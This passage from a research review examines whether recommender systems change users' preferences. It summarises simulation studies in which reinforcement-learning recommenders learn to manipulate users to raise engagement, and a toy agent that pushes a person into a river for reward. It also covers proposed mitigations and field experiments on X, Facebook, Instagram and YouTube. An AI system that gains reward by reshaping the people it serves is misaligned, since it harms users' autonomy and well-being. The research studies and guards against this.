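Kasirzadeh and Evans tested whether a standard algorithm would learn a strategy like the one in the outrage example. Their system made 30 recommendations to each simulated user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The five users ranged from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. The strongly left-wing user started with a 0.4 probability of clicking on a left-wing post and a 0.1 probability of clicking on a centrist or right-wing one. The researchers let recommendations change users in one way. Seeing a post from the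 opposing side made partisan users more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a probability of 0.75.

They trained the system with Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward of each choice in each situation. With left-wing users, it spent about the first quarter of the session mainly on left-wing and centrist posts, which revealed the users' political leaning. During the second quarter it mostly recommended right-wing posts, which these users seldom clicked on. In the second half it recommended left-wing posts, which they now clicked on more often. It did the same with right-wing users, with left and right swapped. It gave the centrist mostly what the centrist already liked, because the built-in effect offered no way to increase its reward by changing that user.

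Kasirzadeh and Evans say that a recommender system exploits "user tampering" when it makes a recommendation that the same training would not have produced if recommendations couldn't change users' preferences. This definition doesn't require knowing what the software intends, but it is hard to apply to a real platform because engineers can remove the influence of recommendations on preferences only in a simulation.

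The gain from tampering was small. A crude policy that recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with the best-performing source earned similar rewards. Yet the algorithm learned to tamper each time the researchers retrained it, and it used the same strategy on partisan users it hadn't encountered in training. The experiment shows that ordinary reinforcement learning can find a way to increase its reward by changing people, if one exists. Testing whether real users react to opposing posts this way requires experiments that measure changes in opinion.

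### Forecasting preference shifts before release

Ideally, a platform would find out how a new policy changes people before releasing it. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to do this with the platform's existing logs.

The platform first trains a preference model on records of what it showed users and what they chose. For each point in a user's history, the model estimates the user's current preferences. To predict the next choice from those preferences, the researchers assume a choice model in which people usually pick what they prefer but sometimes pick something else. Training adjusts the preference model until the predictions match the recorded choices. The preference model thus learns how preferences tend to change after different recommendations.

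The platform can then simulate a policy it has never used. The simulation starts from a real user's history, estimates the user's preferences, lets the new policy choose a list of items, and samples the user's choice from that list. It adds the choice to the history and repeats the process. After many runs, the platform can forecast how the new policy would change its users' preferences.

#### Safe shifts

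The forecast doesn't show which changes are bad. Carroll and colleagues avoid defining bad changes. They name a few courses of preference that they are willing to trust, which they call safe shifts, and measure how far a policy departs from them:

D = Σₜ E[xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · sₜ]

Here xₜ is the item the user chooses at time t, uₜ is the user's preferences at that time under the policy, and sₜ is what those preferences would be under the safe shift. E is the expected value. The distance D is how much more the user values the chosen items than the same user would under the safe shift.

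In the outrage example, ten outrage items are worth 7.5 to the user whose tastes they change, but only 4.0 by the tastes the user started with. The distance between the two values is 3.5, compared with zero for ten calm items.

The paper uses two safe shifts. One keeps the user's initial preferences, and the other follows the preferences the user would develop with random recommendations, as a rough substitute for having no recommender. This leaves open whether preferences formed without a recommender are a sound moral baseline. To train a penalised policy, the researchers score the chosen items by the user's actual preferences, by the initial ones and by those under random recommendations, then add the three scores. The policy therefore gains less from items that the user would like only after their preferences had changed.

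#### The simulated comparison

In the test, each simulated user's preferences were a direction on a circle, and nearly all users started near the same point. Users chose less randomly in some parts of the circle, so a system could get more engagement by shifting their preferences there. The table shows the results when the researchers trained and evaluated systems on the simulated users themselves.

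| Policy | Value by actual preferences (engagement) | Value by initial preferences | Value by preferences under random recommendations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The ordinary long-horizon policy got the most engagement and drove users towards one spot on the circle. Judged by their initial preferences, their eventual choices had slightly negative value. The myopic policy moved them in the same direction, but less. With the penalty, the long-horizon policy went from the worst total to the best, as expected, since the researchers trained it to maximise that total. The fall in engagement is more informative. The researchers call it slight, but engagement was about 30 percent lower than under the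 unpenalised long-horizon policy and 8 percent lower than under the myopic one.

A real platform can't observe its users' true preferences, so the researchers repeated the long-horizon training with the model learned from the logs. The penalised policy again did far better, with a true total of 15.52 against 3.36 for the unpenalised policy. The learned model ranked the two correctly but estimated the unpenalised policy's total at 7.17, more than twice the true figure, so a platform that relied on it would have greatly underestimated how bad that policy was.

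These results all come from simulated users and an assumed choice model. The method still estimated preferences well when the researchers gave it a somewhat inaccurate choice model, but real people may differ more from any simple rule. Their tastes also depend on beliefs, friends and events that the logs don't record. Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which a long-horizon system would gain from changing users, and they acknowledge that not every real setting is like this. They wrote in 2022 that the extent of manipulative influence in practice "has yet to be measured".

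The penalty's weight matters too. Suppose the feed with calm and outrage items gives equal weight to engagement and to value by initial preferences. Over ten rounds, calm now wins by 12.0 to 11.5. But each later outrage item adds 1.3 to the total and each calm item adds 1.2, so the two tie at 15 rounds and outrage wins beyond that. For calm to win at every horizon, value by initial preferences would need a weight of at least 1.5. Engineers can calculate that weight in an example this simple, but on a real platform they would have to find it by trial, using estimates of preferences that no one can check directly.

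### Myopic training and hidden incentives

The most obvious remedy is to keep the system myopic, so that it gains nothing from later changes in the user. In the outrage example, a myopic policy picks the calm item every time. But if the system happens to show the user three outrage items while exploring, the next one will earn 0.7, and a myopic policy will show nothing else from then on. The system then benefits from having changed the user, even though it had no incentive to cause the change.

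Engineers can also bring back the incentive without noticing. Krueger and colleagues trained 20 copies of a simple news recommender on simulated users. Each copy learned only to predict the next click. Every ten steps, an outer procedure replaced the worst fifth with duplicates of the best. The simulation assumed that people become more interested in what they see, so some drift was inevitable. But users' interests drifted faster and further with the outer procedure than without it. Copies that happened to make their users easier to predict scored better later, so the procedure kept them. Among recommenders with accuracy above 60 percent, the procedure led to more drift even at the same accuracy.

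The researchers call this a hidden incentive because changing the training method can reveal it even when the measure of success stays the same. They also studied it in a simple game in which a player who cooperates loses half a point now and gains a full point in the next round, so a truly myopic learner should never cooperate. Ordinary myopic learners didn't, but many did when a selection procedure chose among large groups of them. One version of Q-learning cooperated 80 to 90 percent of the time in three of five runs without any selection procedure. Its consecutive choices tended to match, so it often received the reward for cooperating in the previous round while cooperating again, and it wrongly credited that reward to its current choice.

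A company that repeatedly keeps whichever ranker does best in a three-month test does something similar by hand. Each ranker may be myopic, but three months is long enough for the selection to reward a ranker for changing its users.

To remove the incentive, Krueger and colleagues tried moving the copies between groups of users, so that no copy stayed with one group long enough to benefit from changes it had caused. This worked well in the simple game but not in the news simulation.

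### Ignoring gains made by changing the user

Another remedy lets the system plan ahead but doesn't credit it for rewards it gets by changing preferences. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) illustrates this with an agent that must reach an ice cream before it melts. A person blocks the short path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the water because that brings the largest reward. The paper's agent calculates its rewards as if the person will stay where they are, so it gains nothing by pushing and goes the long way round. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short path.

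When planning the feed, the method would value every future outrage item at 0.4, no matter how many the user would have seen by then. Outrage would total 4.0 over ten rounds, against 6.0 for the alternative, and would also lose over any other number of rounds. If the user came to like outrage for some other reason, the system could account for that in later plans.

Farquhar and colleagues tested three versions of the method in the news simulation from Krueger and colleagues. All three reduced the drift in users' interests without much loss of accuracy, and none added more than 15 percent to training time. But interests still drifted. Training no longer rewarded the system for changing them, but the system still showed people what they liked, and in this simulation that made them like it more. Even random recommendations caused some drift.

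The method is therefore safe only if preferences are "stable", the paper's term for preferences that ordinary recommendations are unlikely to change for the worse as a side effect. The paper's hypothesis is that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people already encounter influences from many directions. The method would not protect someone whose favourite videos are also the ones that would radicalise them.

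The system also needs an estimate of how the user's preferences would develop under some default policy. Beyond a single step, experiments alone can't establish the effect the method needs, so engineers have to rely on a simulation or further assumptions. The simplest approach is to assume that the user's preferences stay as they are now. Kasirzadeh and Evans object that a person who independently develops an interest in politics would then keep getting a feed chosen for their earlier preferences. Updating the model from recent behaviour would fix that, but the updates could also include changes the system had caused.

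### Keeping preferences where they are

Dean and Morgenstern ask more directly whether a system can recommend things people like without changing their tastes. In their model it can, by balancing one item's effect against another's. For the woman whose preferences were 0.6 for woodworking and 0.8 for comedy, the app could alternate between the two kinds of clip. Each clip multiplies her preference for its subject by 1.2, so after one of each, the ratio of the two preferences is back where it began.

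The drawback is that she gives lower ratings than she would eventually give to an endless supply of comedy. The system also needs a sufficiently varied set of items and information about her initial tastes. It can get that information only by showing her items, which changes her tastes. Dean and Morgenstern work out conditions under which the system can still infer her initial tastes from her reactions, but these conditions depend on the equation being right. If it is wrong, for example because woodworking bores her after a while, the pulls on her tastes no longer cancel.

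Keeping users' preferences fixed is also a questionable goal. People often want a music service to help them develop a taste for jazz, or a video app to get them interested in a new hobby. Carroll and colleagues (2022) use initial preferences as one of their safe baselines but reject systems designed to actively keep people as they are.

### Which preferences the system should satisfy

Carroll and colleagues (2024) explain why it is hard to specify a better goal for a recommender system. Reinforcement learning usually evaluates every outcome with one reward function. They let the reward function depend on the user's state of mind, so the same recommendation can be bad according to the user who receives it and good according to the person it helps that user become. Designers then have to decide which of these evaluations counts.

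In the outrage example, the result depends on when the user's preferences are measured. Over three rounds, calm scored 1.8 and outrage 1.5 when each item counted at its value at the time. If the user judges all three items at the end, after three outrage items have raised their value to 0.7 each, outrage scores 2.1 and calm 1.8. If the items are judged by the user's initial preferences, outrage scores lower than calm however long the session lasts.

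Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible goals and find a weakness in each.

| How the system judges its recommendations | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| By the user's preferences at each moment | It can gain by changing them |
| By the user's final preferences | Earlier objections don't count, so it has even more freedom to change them |
| By the user's initial preferences | It can trap people in tastes they would have outgrown |
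| By the preferences the user would have had without the system | It can't help people do better than that, and may still influence them badly |
| By preferences at each moment, with a ban on altering their natural course | It may be able to do almost nothing |
| By the next reward only | It can still choose clickbait, and it is less capable |
| By one set of preferences chosen as correct | Someone has to choose the set |
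| By every set of preferences the user could have, none of which may fare worse than without the system | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

Judging recommendations by a user's initial preferences can even cause the kind of preference change this standard was meant to prevent. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there even after he wants to stop.

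Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning on engagement correspond most closely to the first row, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. The last row is the researchers' proposal. It allows a system to influence users as long as every version of the user would be at least as well off as without it. A language course might qualify, but a feed that converts people to a political cause probably wouldn't, because their unconverted selves would object.

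These small constructed examples prove that each goal can fail, but they don't show how often it would fail on a real service. They also assume that the designers know exactly how every version of the user would evaluate every outcome. Since the difficulties remain even with that knowledge, measuring preferences better wouldn't remove them.

### Long-horizon learning in deployed systems

Platforms have used these methods for years. By 2022, researchers at YouTube, Meta and elsewhere had published work on reinforcement learning for recommendation, with substantial gains on live services. However, systems that use reinforcement learning differ in how far ahead they optimize. Kuaishou's OneRec, described earlier, uses it to improve the recommendations it generates, but that alone doesn't establish its time horizon. Papers from 2025 and 2026 report live tests with horizons ranging from one session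 to several weeks.

*RecoMind* (2025) describes a system that maximises reward over a whole session on a video streaming platform. In a test with 40 million users, its developers compared it with a policy that optimised only one step ahead. With the new system, people watched 8.85 percent more videos, and views of at least ten seconds rose by 15.81 percent. The paper treats these results as signs of greater satisfaction, although watching for ten seconds is weak evidence that someone is satisfied.

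Kuaishou has tried a much longer horizon. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a model that estimates the long-term value of a viewer's relationship with a creator. The company first used it to increase revenue from live streams on a service with more than 100 million users. It then used the model for 20 percent of users of its short-video feed in November and December 2024. Average viewing time rose by 0.131 percent and weekly retention by 0.021 percent. The paper says that a retention gain of this size reflects millions of additional active users, but 0.021 percent of 400 million people, for example, is only 84,000.

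Pinterest, where people save images and links called Pins, has trained its rankers to predict delayed outcomes. The ranker described in *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) predicts whether people will come back to the Pins they save. In a two-month test in 2025 with about 12 million users in each group, clicks on revisited Pins rose by 0.95 to 1.42 percent, with a larger gain over seven days than on the same day. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a system that credits a recommendation with some of what the user does afterwards. The system produced statistically significant gains in engagement in a three-to-four-week test on 1.5 percent of Pinterest's home feed traffic.

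Training can reward a ranker for changing people's interests even if the ranker doesn't plan a sequence of recommendations. If training credits a Pin with everything the user does in the following week, the credit includes activity that occurs because the Pin changed the user's interests. The ranker will then rank similar Pins higher, just as it would if the Pin had served an existing interest well.

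These four papers give good evidence that large platforms use delayed rewards and gain from them. They neither show nor rule out preference manipulation, because they report engagement, return visits and revenue, all of which could rise either because the system had learned fixed tastes better or because it had changed users' tastes. In the Kuaishou test, for example, viewers may have found creators they would always have liked, or they may have grown attached to the creators the model kept showing them.

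A platform could test whether a long-horizon policy changes what users want by randomly assigning some users to that policy and others to a myopic one for several months, then showing both groups the same randomly chosen items. If the groups responded differently, and still did after a break, the long-horizon policy would have changed its users' preferences. To call that manipulation, one would also need to know whether the change increased the policy's reward and whether users had reason to object to it.

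## What field experiments show about effects on users

Critics say that feeds create filter bubbles, in which people mostly see material like what they have already watched or agreed with, and that feeds lead people down rabbit holes, towards increasingly extreme material. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) separates the two ideas, since a feed could serve one-sided videos for years without the videos becoming more extreme. Critics also say that feeds change political opinions, make people use apps compulsively and harm their well-being.

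People with strong views tend to choose one-sided material anyway, so the best tests of these claims randomly assign people to different feeds and then compare their opinions, time online and mood.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues ran an experiment on X without the company's cooperation (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). X let users choose between its ranked "For You" feed and a chronological feed. The researchers recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month, randomly assigned each to one of the feeds, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. In all, 4,965 people completed the final survey.

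At the start, 76 percent of participants used the ranked feed, X's default, and 24 percent had chosen the chronological one. The researchers could therefore measure the effect of turning the algorithm on among the 1,206 people who started with the chronological feed, and of turning it off among the 3,759 who started with the ranked feed. In each case, they compared people who switched with people who stayed on their starting feed. The table shows the effects in standard deviations. For the political attitudes, a positive number means a move towards conservative positions.

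| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | 0.14 | −0.06 |
| Policy priorities | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Belief that criminal investigations of Donald Trump were unacceptable | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin attitudes to the war in Ukraine | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

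Switching the algorithm on had statistically significant effects on every outcome except the one in the last row, and switching it off had no significant effects. The combined effect of 0.12 would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.04 to 0.21, so the true effect could be much smaller or nearly twice as large. On individual questions, people who switched to the algorithm were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the Trump investigations unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively.

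The interval for the effect of switching off, calculated from the published estimate and p-value, runs from about −0.03 to 0.06. This is precise enough to rule out a return of 0.12 towards liberal positions.

The algorithm changed opinions about current issues, but not which party people supported or how warmly they felt towards each party. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that feelings about parties are harder to shift in a few weeks. Opinions seem to have changed among Republicans and Independents but hardly at all among Democrats, though the sample was too small to test this difference reliably.

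#### Accounts that stay in the feed

Hundreds of participants also installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each version of their feed. A language model then labelled the posts.

| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| From news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
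| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

The ranking favoured conservative posts more than liberal ones, but its largest effect was to cut posts from news organisations by more than half. Posts from activists and entertainers filled much of the space.

People who switched to the algorithm also began to follow more conservative activists than the comparison group did, by 0.18 standard deviations, but they did not follow a larger number of liberal accounts. The researchers found that if these people returned to a chronological feed, the share of posts from conservative accounts would be 9 percentage points, or 60 percent, higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched.

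People keep following accounts they found through the algorithm, which could explain why switching it off had no effect. Suppose a woman follows 40 accounts, then follows ten activists the algorithm shows her. If researchers then give her a chronological feed, she still sees the activists. The researchers would compare her with someone who also follows 50 accounts and find little difference, even though the algorithm had changed both people's feeds. If they instead switched the algorithm on for a new user, they would be comparing someone who follows 50 accounts with someone who follows 40.

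A separate experiment also suggests that the accounts people follow can persuade them. During the 2024 US election campaign, researchers gave young adults incentives to follow progressive-minded video creators, and the participants' policy attitudes moved to the left (*How social media creators shape mass politics*, 2025). The experiment tested the influence of creators, not of a ranking algorithm, and the shift was in the opposite political direction from the effect described above.

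#### Limits of the X experiment

The explanation is plausible but incomplete. No participant had the algorithm switched on and then off again, so the researchers used two different groups of people to infer that its effects persist. The evidence on new follows comes from only 556 of the people who began on the chronological feed, because the others did not share their account names.

People who had chosen the chronological feed were somewhat older and better educated, and more of them used X for news. The results barely changed when the researchers reweighted the groups to match on such traits, but reweighting can't correct for traits nobody measured. For example, people who turn an algorithm off may want more control over what they read and may react more strongly when they lose it. Random assignment makes the 0.12 effect credible for people who began on the chronological feed, but the effect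 may differ for everyone else.

Compliance is a smaller problem. About 85 percent of participants said they had stayed on their assigned feed always or most of the time. The researchers could check this for participants with the browser extension, and 89 percent of them were on their assigned feed.

The largest uncertainty is how far the result applies beyond X in 2023. Politics was unusually prominent on X, and the company has since rewritten its ranking algorithm. An algorithm that promoted both political sides equally might shift individuals in opposite directions and leave the average unchanged.

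### Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election

Meta and outside academics ran a larger set of experiments around the 2020 US presidential election. Meta made the changes and supplied the data, while the academics had the final say over what the papers reported. The table lists five changes they tested on consenting users.

| Change to the feed | Effect on what people saw | Effect on political attitudes |
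|---|---|---|
| Chronological order | More political and untrustworthy content, and less uncivil content on Facebook | None detected |
| No reshared posts | Less than half as much political news | None detected, but people knew less about the news |
| Fewer posts from like-minded sources | Like-minded share fell from 53.7% to 36.2% | None detected |
| No posts from untrustworthy sources | About 70% less of this content | None detected |
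| No political advertisements | No political advertisements for six weeks | None detected |

#### The chronological feed

Andrew Guess, Neil Malhotra and Jennifer Pan led the experiment closest to the one on X. They moved some users of Facebook and Instagram to a chronological feed for three months. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) reports no significant change in affective polarization, issue polarization, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

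Switching to a chronological feed changed what users saw, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*. On Facebook, uncivil posts fell by 43 percent, but political content rose by 15 percent and content from untrustworthy sources rose by 69 percent, from 2.6 percent of the feed. A chronological feed is therefore not a neutral or cleaner version of the ranked one.

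Meta was also using 63 emergency measures to limit falsehoods at the time, starting in early November 2020. Marian-Andrei Rizoiu of the University of Technology Sydney (UTS) cites an estimate that these measures reduced the share of untrustworthy content in ordinary ranked feeds by about 24 percent (UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare*, 2026). Some of the difference between the two feeds may therefore reflect the temporary measures.

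#### Like-minded and untrustworthy sources

Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) tested the filter-bubble claim in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*. They first measured what all active adult users in the United States saw. The median user got 50.4 percent of their content from friends, pages and groups that shared their political leaning, and 14.7 percent from those that leaned the other way. Only about a fifth of users got more than three-quarters of their content from like-minded sources. Political content made up just 6.9 percent of the median user's feed.

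Most of this one-sidedness would remain without the ranking. In *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, Iyer (2023) reports that like-minded sources supplied 53.7 percent of posts in the ranked feed and 48.1 percent in the chronological one. The ranking also slightly raised the share of posts from sources on the other side, from 18.7 to 20.7 percent, so it mainly displaced sources in the political middle.

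Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded content by about a third for some of their 23,377 participants, who didn't know which group they were in. Much of the replacement content came from politically mixed sources rather than opposing ones. These users were more likely than the control group to react to the like-minded posts they did see. After up to three months, the researchers found no measurable effect on any of eight main attitudes and could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more.

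The newest experiment in the series removed sources that Meta's fact-checkers had repeatedly caught publishing falsehoods. *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026) reports no measurable effects, even among people who had seen a lot of this content. But Rizoiu points out that the intervention removed only about three of the 250 posts a typical Facebook participant saw each day. Sources the fact-checkers had missed also counted as trustworthy.

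Exposure to untrustworthy sources was very uneven. These sources supplied 1.1 percent of what the median Facebook user saw, while 23 percent of users received nearly 80 percent of all content from them. Average exposure can therefore look reassuringly low even when a minority of users sees a great deal of this content.

Removing political advertisements also had no detectable effects in an experiment with 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users (*The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, 2026).

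### Why the null results don't clear the algorithm

The experiment on X is one reason to be cautious about the Meta results. Most of the Meta participants had probably used ranked feeds for years, and they kept their friends, groups and followed pages during the experiments. If the ranking had helped build those networks or had already changed people's views, a few months without it might not undo the effect. In that case, finding no change after removing the ranking wouldn't show that it had never had an effect.

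The changes were also small compared with what critics blame on social media. Cunningham (2023) notes that the first three experiments on Facebook's feed found effects on affective polarization of less than 0.03 standard deviations, measured after about six weeks on average. Affective polarization in the United States rose by about 1.1 standard deviations over 40 years. Cunningham roughly estimates that the total effect of social media could be 10 or 20 times larger than the measured effects, because the experiments changed only part of individual users' feeds for a short time. An effect 20 times larger could be as much as 0.6 standard deviations, more than half of the 40-year rise.

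The experiments can't rule out an effect that large, but the calculation isn't evidence of one. Cunningham doubts that social media caused most of the rise in polarization. Polarization was growing long before social media existed, and between 1996 and 2012 it grew most among the groups least likely to use the internet. Other countries with widespread social media use have not had a consistent increase.

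Taking people off a platform is a much stronger test than reordering their feed. In a 2018 experiment, paying people to leave Facebook for a month lowered an index of political polarization by 0.16 standard deviations. Cunningham points out that much of the drop came from a question about what news people had seen, and that affective polarization did not change significantly. In 2020, researchers paid some users to deactivate Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the election. Leaving reduced self-reported net votes for Trump, but the effect did not meet the study's preregistered threshold for significance.

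Changes to ranking can shift affective polarization, however. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed it by reranking hostile political posts. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) reports that other redesigned rankings reduced it.

### Filter bubbles and rabbit holes on YouTube

Researchers often study YouTube's recommendations using bots that watch videos as a person might. *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023) used 100,000 of them. YouTube recommended videos that matched the bots' political leanings. As the bots followed more recommendations, a growing proportion of the videos came from extremist, conspiratorial or otherwise problematic channels, with the largest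 increase for right-leaning bots. The videos did not become meaningfully more extreme in ideology.

That result doesn't show what people would have watched without the recommendations. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) addressed this question using the viewing histories of 125 real users, including 93 who watched far-right channels. For each user, four bots watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube would treat them alike. One bot then watched the next 60 videos in the user's history. The other three followed YouTube's recommendations, with one choosing the top sidebar suggestion, one a random sidebar suggestion and one a random homepage suggestion.

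On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the bot that copied the user. The gap was small for users who watched centrist news and largest for the heaviest far-right viewers. In another test, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate videos, and far-right suggestions almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos, though they lasted longer on the homepage.

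The two studies are compatible. Recommendations can include more problematic channels as a person keeps clicking and still be milder than what that person would choose. But Hosseinmardi and colleagues treat the gap between what a user watches and what recommendation-following bots watch as the user's own preference. If earlier recommendations had helped create that preference, the method would attribute their influence to the user. The viewing histories date from 2021 and 2022, so they can't show what YouTube recommended before it changed its algorithm in 2019.

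Researchers disagree about which way YouTube's recommendations lean politically. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier study that found a centre-right bias in recommendations for all users, while an audit with 360 bots found a left-leaning bias in the United States (*YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*).

#### Testing people instead of bots

Studies that use bots cannot measure changes in people's opinions, so Liu and colleagues built a site that looked like YouTube and invited people to use it. In three of their four experiments, each participant started with a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose what to watch next from four recommendations. In the slanted version, three of the four usually came from the same side as the video just watched, while in the balanced version, two came from each side. Participants could watch up to five videos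 and answered questions afterwards.

The fourth experiment tested rabbit holes by showing participants a sequence of videos that either stayed at the same level of extremity or became more extreme. Together, the four experiments included 8,883 people.

The recommendations changed which videos people chose and how long they stayed, but the researchers detected no substantial effect on political attitudes. The starting video did affect people with moderate views, so the videos could persuade some viewers. The difference between the slanted and balanced recommendations may have been too small to matter in a session of 15 to 30 minutes.

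These results are good evidence against the idea that YouTube quickly radicalises ordinary viewers, but they provide much less evidence about rare cases. If slanted recommendations radicalised one viewer in 1,000, a sample of 8,883 would include only about nine such people even if everyone had received the slanted version, and those nine would barely affect the average. Among YouTube's more than 2 billion monthly users, the same rate would mean over 2 million people.

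### Compulsive use and well-being

Ranking clearly increases the time people spend on some platforms. In the 2020 chronological-feed experiment, people who kept the ranked feed spent 73 percent more time each day than the average US monthly user, while people with the chronological feed spent only 37 percent more. Dividing 137 by 173 shows that the chronological group spent about a fifth less time than the ranked group. (Iyer's summary gives a reduction of 73 percent, apparently by misreading the first figure.)

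Some of that time went to other apps. According to Iyer, people with the chronological feed spent 2.19 more hours on TikTok and 5.63 more hours on YouTube over the study, or about five minutes a day combined. A feed that is easier to leave may therefore reduce total screen time by less than it reduces time on its own app.

Sessions can lengthen because the videos are better or because they are harder to resist, as in the two-selves model. Longer sessions therefore don't necessarily mean compulsive use, in which people continue even though they want to stop. The ranking experiments described here measured time and engagement, which can't separate these explanations. Researchers could separate them by asking people before each session how long they want to stay, then testing whether the ranked feed makes them exceed that time by more than a comparison feed does.

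The evidence on well-being also depends on whether researchers change the ranking or remove the platform. Gauthier and colleagues found no significant effect on well-being from switching X's algorithm on or off. Based on the published estimate and p-value, any improvement from switching it off was probably no larger than about 0.03 standard deviations. The estimate for switching it on is less precise and does not rule out a harm of up to about 0.1 standard deviations.

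In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues compared people who deactivated an account for the six weeks before the 2020 election with people who deactivated it for only the first of those weeks. Leaving Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041. The Facebook effect would move someone from the median to about the 52nd percentile.

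These average benefits are small, and they may not come from avoiding ranking. Deactivation also removes friends' posts, advertisements, notifications and arguments about an approaching election, and it frees time for other things. Participants knew they had left, so their expectations could have affected their answers. The effects may also be larger for some groups. In an exploratory analysis, the Facebook benefit came mainly from people over 35 and the Instagram benefit from women under 25.

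### What individual random assignment misses

Like Facebook's test of its 2018 ranking change, these experiments miss any effect that reaches both groups. Suppose engagement ranking leads creators to post angrier material, which raises users' scores on an anger scale from 50 to 56, whichever feed they have. Seeing posts in ranked order adds one more point. Comparing the two groups would show an effect of one point, the difference between 57 and 56, although ranking had raised anger by seven points among people with the ranked feed.

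Friends create a similar problem. Iyer notes that people in the chronological group still saw posts from friends whose own feeds were ranked.

The bias can also affect studies of well-being. Someone who quits Instagram while their friends stay may miss invitations and conversations there. If their friends all left too, the group might make its plans elsewhere, so a study of individual deactivation could underestimate the benefit of everyone leaving. It could also overestimate that benefit if the person who quits gains peace and quiet but still hears important news from friends who stayed.

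#### Simulating a change for everyone

*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello, 2026) simulates giving a whole country a different feed, which would be difficult to do in a real experiment. It uses retweets of Italian politicians and news outlets on Twitter from 2018 to 2022. The model first estimates whose posts each user sees, based on how often the politicians and outlets post and what similar users have retweeted. It then estimates which posts the user retweets, based on that user's past behaviour.

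To simulate a chronological feed, the researchers removed the influence of similar users. Each person saw posts only from politicians and outlets they had retweeted the month before, in proportion to how often each one posted. On average, users made 1.5 fewer retweets a month. Each user's attention spread across the equivalent of about one more politician or outlet, out of the 75 to 90 in the monthly data. Audiences also became less divided into separate groups in every simulation where all users got the new feed, and in 86 percent of simulations where only a random 10 percent got it.

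An experiment that surveys people about their attitudes wouldn't measure how much the audiences of different politicians overlap. The simulation shows that this overlap could change even if nobody's feelings about the other party did. However, part of the result probably follows from how the model was built, since similar users' choices draw people towards the same sources in the ranked version.

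The simulation also leaves out the main effects that experiments on individual users miss. Pisani and colleagues kept the politicians' and outlets' posts as they were, so the model can't show whether creators would post more calmly under a chronological feed. It doesn't carry effects from one user to another or from one month to the next. Simulated users also can't start retweeting new accounts, although X's algorithm may have had its lasting effect through the new accounts people followed. To measure these effects, researchers would need to change the feed for whole communities that have little contact with one another and follow them long enough for creators to adapt.

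The table lists the best evidence on each outcome. High confidence means another good experiment in the same setting would probably produce a similar result.

| Outcome | Best evidence | Size | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter bubbles | Data on all US Facebook users and the chronological-feed experiment, 2020 | Half of the median user's content came from like-minded sources; ranking added about 6 percentage points in the experiment | High for Facebook in 2020 |
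| Radicalisation | YouTube bots and the experiments by Liu and colleagues | No detectable average effect on attitudes in one session | Moderate for typical viewers; low for vulnerable minorities and long exposure |
| Opinions on current issues | Gauthier and colleagues | 0.12 standard deviations towards conservative positions when switched on; about zero when switched off | Moderate for X in 2023; low for other platforms |
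| Affective polarization | Experiments on Facebook and X | Less than about 0.03 standard deviations when researchers changed Facebook's feed | High for the short term; low for effects over years |
| Time spent | Chronological-feed experiment on Meta's platforms, 2020 | About a fifth less time without ranking | High |
| Compulsive use | No direct test in these ranking experiments | Unknown | Low |
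| Well-being: effect of ranking | Gauthier and colleagues | No detectable effect | Low to moderate |
| Well-being: effect of using the platform | Allcott and colleagues | Improvement of 0.04 to 0.06 standard deviations after leaving | Moderate |
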